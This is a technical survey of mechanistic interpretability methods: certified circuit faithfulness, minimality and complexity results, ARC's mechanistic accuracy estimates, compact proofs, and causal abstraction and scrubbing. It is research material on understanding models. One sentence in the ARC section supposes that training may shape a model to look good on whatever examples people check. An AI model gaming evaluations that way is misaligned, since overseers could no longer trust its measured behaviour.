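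The toy model from earlier sections has a margin of 1 on all ten inputs, so any circuit whose logit difference is always less than 1 away from the model's must give the same answers. Such a circuit must include the interfering part, which causes the model's errors. Without that part, a circuit's logit difference is never negative, while the model's is −1 on the two inputs it gets wrong. The circuit made of the 1.4 component and the interfering part meets the tolerance because it is off by 0.6 on every input, although its standard faithfulness score is 0. The 0.6 component has a perfect score of 1 but does not meet the tolerance, because it is off by 1.6 on the two inputs the model gets wrong.

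### What the published certificates bound

In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues bound something weaker, the gap between the circuit's score and the model's score for the correct class. They call this gap the logit difference, although it involves only one class. A small gap does not guarantee that the circuit and the model choose the same class. If the model gives the right class 5 and a wrong class 4, a circuit that gives them 5 and 7 has a gap of zero but chooses the wrong class.

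They also tried two alternatives on handwritten digits, using a network with 34 neurons. One limits the gap between the circuit and the model to 4 on each of the ten class scores, which guarantees the same answer only where the model's margin is above 8. Even so, the certified circuits needed 28 of the 34 neurons on average. The other requires the circuit to keep the model's winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the model's margin. Its circuits needed only 12 neurons, but a third class could still overtake both.

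The test of winner against runner-up could certify a mistake directly if the winning class were the model's wrong answer, but nobody has tried this yet. Hadad and colleagues built their regions only around images that the model classifies correctly or, in a task with a numerical answer, around images with a small error. The method doesn't require this restriction. A region around a correctly classified image may also contain altered versions that the model gets wrong, and the certificate applies to those too.

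### How sampled and certified circuits compare

Hadad and colleagues ran the search twice on each of four vision networks. One version checked each removal only on three sample images, and the other used the verifier to try to prove the match over the region around those images. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance over the same region. In the table, a component is a neuron for the handwritten digits and a filter (a small pattern detector applied across the whole image) for the other tasks.

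| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: robust | Sampled circuit: time | Certified circuit: size | Certified circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
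| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, which follows from how the search builds them. The failure of most sampled circuits, which were only slightly smaller, is more informative. A circuit fails if its score for the correct class drifts beyond the tolerance anywhere in the region, even if its answer stays the same. When the test was whether the winning class kept its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits passed.

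The main drawback of a certificate is the computing time it requires. Finding a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with a certificate and a quarter of a second without one, on a network that is tiny by current standards. The verifier had 45 seconds for each check, and Hadad and colleagues left out the 1 to 5% of cases where it could not determine whether the sampled circuit was robust.

Stronger certificates also need larger circuits. On the digits, tightening the tolerance from 3 to 0.5 raised the average size from 12 neurons to 22. Widening the region from 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel raised the average size from 16 to 29, and none of the sampled circuits were robust over the wider region. A certificate that covers a mistake with a narrow margin needs a tight tolerance, so its circuit may be too large to explain much.

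The results for substitute values were similar. Circuits found with zeros or averages were robust in 33 to 63% of cases, while certified circuits were about the same size and always robust. But the certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and the percentages exclude those cases.

### Four grades of minimality

A certificate of agreement is of little use if the circuit is almost the whole network, so Hadad and colleagues also ask what can be proved about size. They distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components are

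$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network combines all six by XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is simply $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it gives $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks faithfulness | All six components |
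| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks faithfulness | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ breaks it but removing $v_6$ changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of the five changes the output, so the set is also locally minimal. The set $v_1, v_2, v_3$ has the same weakness as the earlier example with parts that output +1 and −1. Since $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, both can be removed together, and $v_1$ is sufficient on its own.

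Subset-minimality rules out such spare pairs but does not single out one circuit. This network has five subset-minimal circuits: $v_1$ alone, and any pair with one of $v_2, v_3$ and one of $v_4, v_5$. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise says that formal methods in general, including proofs about a model's accuracy, certify behaviour without identifying a unique correct circuit.

### Why it helps if adding parts does no harm

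Greedy removal can stop too early because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the XOR network, $v_1$ alone is faithful, adding $v_2$ makes the circuit unfaithful, and then adding $v_3$ makes it faithful again. A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck with all three components because every path to $v_1$ alone passes through an unfaithful circuit.

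The problem disappears if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, and let $c$ be a component of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. When the search tested $c$, the other remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, they were faithful too, so the search would have removed $c$.

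Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it checks a range of inputs and a range of substitute values together, under two conditions. One is that the region supplying the substitutes contains the whole input region. A proof that a circuit passes the test must then allow for every value a component outside the circuit could take, including its value in the current run. Adding the component to the circuit fixes it at that current value, so the proof for the smaller circuit already covers every case for the larger one.

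The second condition is that any mix of values from different inputs still belongs to the range being checked. Real networks can easily violate this. If two neurons always have equal values, taking one neuron's value from one image and the other's from a different image can give an unequal pair that no single image produces. Subset-minimality is guaranteed only where both conditions hold.

A circuit that passes a monotonic test also passes the stricter test from the previous section, which requires the circuit to keep matching the model no matter which of the other parts are switched back on. The match therefore cannot depend on leaving out a part that interferes with the answer.

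To look for the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so for all blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit. Even 34 neurons form 6,579 groups of up to three, so they did not check larger groups. A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the greedy circuits for handwritten digits were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass.

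### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

These searches will probably continue to require a lot of computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with network size. They also define a faithful circuit as one that gives the same output as the model, $C(x) = M(x)$.

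The basic problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the model's output on one particular input. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. One can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known algorithm can always find one in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

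Finding a circuit that matches the model on every possible input is even harder. This problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a complexity class one level above NP, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a counterexample among all the inputs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

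Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A search can list the components, remove the first half, and then remove more or fewer depending on whether the rest still matches the model, until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the match. For the 72 filters in the CIFAR-10 network, this takes about seven checks, compared with 72 for one greedy pass and up to 2,628 for repeated passes. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts, and each check is slow if it requires a formal proof over a region.

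These worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons show that every fast method fails on some networks, but trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is the right place to start because little is known about which properties of trained networks would make the search tractable. The results also suggest caution about the word "minimal" in papers that use fast searches on large models, because it may mean only that the search found nothing else to remove.

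### Stability when the examples change

Another kind of certificate concerns the search rather than the circuit's output. Since small changes to a dataset can change which circuit a method finds, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, set out to guarantee that each component's place in the circuit survives a few changes to the examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

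1. Delete each example at random with probability $p$ and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component appears in the resulting circuit.
3. Include a component if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%, and exclude it if its share is reliably below $1 - \tau$.
4. Make no certified decision about the rest, and leave them out of the circuit.

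The guarantee depends on the runs that a change to the data cannot affect. If someone replaces $r$ examples, all $r$ are deleted in a fraction $p^r$ of the runs, and those runs are exactly as before. A component's share can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A share of $\tau$ remains a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives the largest number of changes the certificate can cover:

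$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For their image models, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. Changing one example can lower a component's share by up to 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Changing two can lower it by up to 0.64, to 0.31, so the certificate covers only one change. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they could certify nine changes by deleting 95% of the sentences in each run, which left only about five of the 100.

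The proof is slightly weaker than the headline claim that the circuit stays unchanged. It shows that a component keeps its majority, but the method includes a component only if its share is above $\tau$. A component whose share fell from 0.96 to 0.56 would still have a majority, but a new run of the method would leave it out.

Stability is also different from faithfulness, as tests on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, show. The full model, ResNet-101, gets 7% of them right and its certified circuits get 94% right, so the circuits and the model must disagree on at least 87% of the images. The circuits score so high partly because each is specific to one class and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A certified circuit also outscores GPT-2 small, by 91% to 79%, on a harder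 version of IOI with distracting text added.

Anani and colleagues present these gains as evidence that their method removes spurious features. The gains are welcome if the goal is a better classifier, but they are a warning sign when explaining the model's mistakes, because the method may also drop components that matter only for a rare error. Such a component may enter the circuit only when a particular example is present. If $p = 0.6$, that example is present in 40% of the runs, so the component falls far short of the threshold for keeping it.

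### Attempts with language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that the kind of verification Hadad and colleagues use is hard to scale to modern transformers. The most ambitious attempt so far, Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), required rebuilding the model. Somani took a network the size of GPT-2 small, removed its normalisation steps, replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs, and then adjusted how those programs write their results into the network. This produced a circuit with three edges that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

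A solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic statements exactly, proved that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also proved that each edge is needed on some prompt and that the choice stays the same under any small enough disturbance to the network's final state. How large the disturbance can be depends on the circuit's margin, as in the two-answer case above. Running every prompt in a finite list would be enough to determine whether the circuit agrees with a reference, so the solver adds most when it covers a continuous range of disturbances.

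Somani says that the proof applies to the rebuilt network, not the original. The proof compares the circuit with a reference program that gives the correct answers, so it establishes that the circuit does the task. His separate condition for faithfulness requires the circuit to choose the same answer as the model on every prompt in the list.

He had less success verifying circuits found in the usual way. Small circuits were repeatedly almost exact but made errors on inputs outside the data used to find them. For choosing between square and curly brackets, a task with the same logic as the quotation marks, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Results from one model can't establish that this is typical, but they suggest that a small circuit in an ordinary language model may match the model well on average without matching it on every input.

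### Inputs outside the region, and what the parts mean

Each certificate from Hadad and colleagues covers three images and their near copies. A different photograph of a bird usually differs from the first by far more than the 0.015 limit in most pixels, so a certificate for one guarantees nothing about the other. The 100 CIFAR-10 certificates describe 100 separately found circuits, ten for each class, and none of them is a proven circuit for recognising birds in general. The certificates cover an unnoticed mistake only if it is close to one of the chosen images.

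Certifying agreement over a wider region of inputs would not show what the circuit's parts do. In the XOR network, $v_1$ and the pair $v_2, v_4$ both match the full network on every possible input, which is the strongest agreement a certificate could establish. Yet $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while the pair recovers $x_2$ by combining $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Finding out which of these the network relies on requires looking inside it, and here the network contains both.

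Hadad and colleagues tried to interpret one certified circuit, for a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. It contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. They compared the picture with a version altered to disrupt the circuit and found that much of the change was below the bird, where the extra filter was strongly active and the three filters common to both circuits were not. They suggest that the extra filter may help steady the signal there. This is a reasonable guess from one picture, but the certificate's validity doesn't depend on it.

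## Can knowledge of the mechanism predict how often a model errs?

If researchers fully understood how a network works, they could calculate from its weights how often it fails, without testing it on sample inputs. They have done this for a few tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, treats explaining a model's performance as making this calculation. This standard is stricter than faithfulness. To meet it, an account of an imperfect model must also explain the model's errors, because an account of only how the model finds right answers would predict 100% accuracy.

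### Mechanistic estimates and how to judge them

ARC calls a figure deduced from a model's structure a mechanistic estimate. With sampling, if a model gets 953 of 1,000 random inputs right, one infers that it gets about 95.3% right in general, without learning why. A mechanistic estimator may also run the model on some inputs, but it may not assume that the untested ones are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network with $n$-bit inputs, where a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0. If the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries, sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because no one has yet found a reason in the weights for the other inputs to behave like those hundred. ARC says it has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

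Crude estimates are easy to produce. For example, if a model chooses between ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an estimate of a model's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If the model's accuracy is $p$, testing it on $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. A single estimate can be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many models, for instance copies of one model with noise added to the weights. ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that a good enough explanation always allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling. The full version of the principle requires the explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that it can't simply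 include the answer.

This test is easy to pass when errors are rare. A LessWrong post, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, notes that a guess of zero is very accurate for a rare event. If a model fails on a share $q$ of inputs, guessing that it never fails gives a squared error of $q^2$, while sampling $N$ inputs gives about $q/N$. Sampling does better only once $N$ exceeds $1/q$.

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a correctly predicted coin toss carries one bit. The total is

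$$\text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of explanation, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to $1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107$ bits. The bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so the final OR is always TRUE. An explanation that checks this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

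ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise, meaning the surprise of the explanation plus whatever surprise remains given it, is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the model. A long list of exceptions takes many bits to state, so it is a good explanation of a model's mistakes only if nothing shorter accounts for them.

### Deriving the error rate of a 10-parameter network

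In January 2026 ARC published a set of small networks as test cases for this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These read one number at a time and update a hidden state $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n$$

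Here $x_t$ is the next number, $n$ is the length of the list and the three $W$ matrices hold all the parameters. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and should output the position of the smaller one. It gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong.

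To find out why, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became +1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. If $x_0$ is positive, the two neurons then end with the values

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \alpha x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}(\beta x_0 - x_1), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 \le \beta$$

The first neuron favours position 0 and the second favours position 1. When the numbers are far apart, only one neuron is on and the answer is always right. When they are nearly equal, both are on. If their output weights have sizes $p$ and $q$, position 1 leads position 0 by

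$$\Delta = q(\beta x_0 - x_1) - p(x_1 - \alpha x_0) = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with $a_0 = p\alpha + q\beta$ and $a_1 = p + q$. A perfect network would have $a_0 = a_1$, so that its answer changed exactly where the two numbers are equal. In the trained network, the two coefficients differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The same happens, with different coefficients, when $x_0$ is negative.

The error rate follows from geometry. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the correct boundary between the two answers is the line $x_1 = x_0$, at 45 degrees. The network's boundary is $x_1 = (a_0/a_1)\,x_0$, whose slope differs from 1 by $\varepsilon \approx 1/2^{11}$. Near 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by $\varepsilon$ turns it by $\varepsilon/2$ radians. The network therefore errs in two thin wedges, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative, with a combined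 angle of $\varepsilon$. Normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The derivation also shows that the errors are caused by pairs of numbers that differ by less than about 0.05%.

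ARC made this estimate with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of test inputs for the same precision. The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the regions where the numbers are far apart, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training and is fairly comfortable calling its explanation a full understanding.

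### Larger networks and better ones built by hand

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately, as ARC did for the smaller network, would no longer count as an adequate explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Its estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than with the first.

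The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can describe five of its neurons approximately. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. The other three hold a maximum minus the latest number. Two of these maxima leave out one of the recent numbers. Such a "leave-one-out" maximum is useful because it differs from the overall maximum only if the missing number was the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. (All of these maxima treat negative numbers as zero.)

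From each analysis, ARC was able to build a better network by hand.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | Estimate from the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.992% | 100% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | None that matches sampling |

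The hand-built network for two numbers sets every weight to +1 or −1, so $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the boundary is exactly right. The one for ten numbers uses 22 hidden neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima.

Building a good network shows that ARC knows a good algorithm for the task, but not that the trained network uses it. The hand-built network for ten numbers is wrong about 1% of the time, while the trained one is wrong 4.7% of the time. Using 99% to estimate the trained network's accuracy gives the same squared error as one would expect from testing it on about 33 random inputs. The trained network also has fewer neurons, 16 in total, and ARC has not matched most of them to neurons in the hand-built version. Eleven, most of them densely connected, remain largely unexplained, and ARC has not measured how much its approximations for the other five affect the answer. The errors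 could come from the network's smaller size, the unexplained neurons, or the parts of the other five that the approximations miss.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and several people worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One commenter approximated the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted well overall ($R^2 = 0.992$) but less well on some subsets (about 0.95). The commenter had not looked at most of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

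Another comment reports that setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The network's method for comparing the top two therefore seems sound, and its mistakes appear to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Later comments describe how the hidden state encodes position, and one breaks the network's computation into linear steps. ARC replied to this work by asking for an accuracy estimate that deduces correlations from the weights instead of observing them. None of the comments derives the 95.3% figure this way.

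### Compact proofs

A related approach uses knowledge of the mechanism to prove a lower limit on accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Unlike the certificates of agreement in the previous section, its proofs compare the full model with the right answers and cover every possible input.

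Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this account into programs that read a model's weights and calculate a lower limit on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy. For any part of the model that the account does not explain, the programs use the values that would lower accuracy the most, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

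They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs.

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second method works because a model with this architecture that is correct on certain simple lists must also be correct on more varied ones. It needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The third method needs even fewer operations, but it uses slightly inaccurate simplifications of the model and has to allow for the worst possible effect of each one.

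Across 102 proof methods, shorter proofs generally gave looser limits. Among proofs of similar length, the limit tended to be tighter for models that fitted the account more closely, which is some evidence that tightness measures the quality of an explanation. But tightness also depends on the proof technique. Without one trick for bounding sums, the average for the third method falls from 70% to 35%, though the proofs are about the same length.

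These limits are poor predictions of how often a model errs. The models' true error rate averages 0.08%, while the proofs in the second row allow up to 4.7% and those in the third up to 30%. A lower limit on accuracy gives only an upper limit on errors, so it can't establish that a model makes any mistakes.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each explanation, they built an idealised version of the trained network and counted an input as proved correct if the idealised network's margin was larger than the greatest possible difference between the two networks. An earlier explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. Their fuller explanation gave a bound of at least 95%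 for 45 of the 100 networks, but 0% for roughly half. Its proofs ran about three times faster than trying every input.

All of these networks were almost perfectly accurate, so the zeros come from gaps in the explanation rather than mistakes by the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor limits departed from the proposed mechanism. Some of these also had a higher training loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Compact proofs revealed these differences, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Ordinary interventions were less informative because they gave similar results even on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit. A limit of 0% is still weak evidence against an explanation, since the earlier one identified real features of the networks that a more careful proof might have used.

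The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, which are harder to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues analysed the MLP in a small transformer that adds numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that its neurons act like the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every pair of numbers.

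All of these proofs required people to work out the mechanism first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's activity in many layers with one set of features. The method treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and bounds the effect of the rest. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The method can give useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but across the whole model the errors add up until the proof guarantees nothing.

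### Is the standard too strict for large models?

ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues but considers proofs unrealistic for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, even if most interactions are accidental and cancel out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single attention head. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is also hard in general. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

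ARC gives up certainty but still requires reasoning from the weights. Its "heuristic explanations" assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the estimate is then revised. For the transformers that find the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were.

This default is risky for imperfect models. ARC's example is an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes the information to a later one. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the signal, while in a heuristic explanation one would assume there is none until somebody finds it. GPT-2 small contains parts of this kind, the negative name movers, and an estimate made before anyone noticed them would have overstated the model's preference for the right name. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search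 for structure will find such parts.

So far, the best results are for networks that have not been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computing for the same error. They also sometimes gave reasonable estimates for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computing. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve these methods, again for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

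A network gets its mechanisms from training, and ARC's methods for random networks do not track the structure that training adds. ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks. On the general problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, ARC says it does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

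Even if the approach succeeds, ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to calculate the error rate. Such an explanation would pass ARC's tests without helping people understand why the model fails, which is usually why they look for a circuit.

The derivation for the 10-parameter network also relied on normally distributed inputs, but no formula describes the questions people ask a language model. ARC would learn about the inputs from samples and still analyse the model through its weights. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good on whatever examples people check, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data to fool them. ARC has done little concrete work on this.

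## Does a faithful circuit show which algorithm the model runs?

A faithful circuit usually does not show which algorithm the model runs, because faithfulness compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model, and different algorithms can give the same outputs. Evidence for an algorithm has to come from the values inside the network and how later parts use them. This is especially important for an imperfect model, because researchers may want to say that it follows the right method but sometimes makes mistakes, and they can't determine from a faithfulness score whether that is true.

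### Four claims about a circuit

It is easy to slide from a weak claim about a circuit to a much stronger one. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, there are four possible claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. The 26 heads are enough to produce the behaviour when the other heads are ablated.
2. GPT-2 small uses those heads when nothing is ablated.
3. Each head has a particular role, such as copying the name it attends to.
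4. Together the heads carry out an algorithm: find the repeated name, rule it out and output the other one.

Faithfulness is direct evidence that the heads are enough for the task, at least with the inputs and ablation tested. To show that the model uses them, researchers have to experiment on the full model, either by removing the heads to see whether the behaviour fails or by switching other parts back on alongside the circuit to see whether the circuit still matches the model. Some of the pruned pronoun circuits were enough for the task, but the full model worked differently.

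*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, distinguishes whether a head belongs to a circuit from what it does there. Ablating a head can show that it matters without showing what it does. Testing the head by itself gives better evidence of its role. For example, Wang and colleagues fed names through the name movers and usually got the same names out. A head's role can also differ between the full model and a circuit. One negative name mover lowers the right name's score in the full model but can pick out the right name when almost everything else is ablated.

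Even a correct list of roles may not settle how the parts work together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad \text{answer} = [B_1 = B_2]$$

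where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Another system could compute $D_1 = [x_1 = x_2]$, work out the answer $D_2$ from all four objects at once, and output $D_2$. The two systems agree on every input, so no faithfulness score could separate them, but the second never computes whether the second pair matches.

### Causal abstraction: swapping values inside the network

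Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network. They then change the variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the two outputs still agree. In the usual version, the new value comes from a run on another input. For the matching task, a test of $B_2$ might go as follows:

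1. Choose a base input where the first pair matches and the second does not. The answer is no.
2. Choose a source input where the first pair does not match and the second does. The answer is again no.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input with $B_2$ taken from the source input. Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm predicts yes.
4. Run the network on the base input, replace the values that supposedly hold $B_2$ with those from the source run, and see whether it answers yes.

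This test separates the two systems. Copying $D_2$ from the source run would copy the source's answer, "no". The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which it gives the predicted output.

A network seldom stores a variable in a neat set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, a common method, therefore learns a map $\phi$ that rewrites the network's internal state in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in the original space. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the matching task in which no sets of neurons fitted the three-step algorithm, but a rotation of one layer did.

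*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions, in its most general form, does not show where the network represents each variable. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could fit the same small network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

### Causal scrubbing: swapping values that should not matter

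Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. With causal abstraction, researchers often check that a swap changes the output in the way an algorithm predicts. With causal scrubbing, they make every swap that should leave the output unchanged if their account is right, then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

A small transformer can be trained to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One possible algorithm checks that there are as many closing parentheses as opening ones and that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. If researchers think that one attention head carries only the result of the count, they could replace its output on "())(" with its output on "(())". Both strings have two of each parenthesis, but only the second is balanced, so if the head also carried the result of the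 other check, the replacement would change the model's output. The researchers would also replace the value of any part they consider irrelevant with its value on a random string.

The result is usually a share of the model's performance:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, and the random baseline is the average loss when outputs are matched with the wrong inputs. A share of 1 means the swaps did not raise the average loss, and a share of 0 means they raised it to the random baseline.

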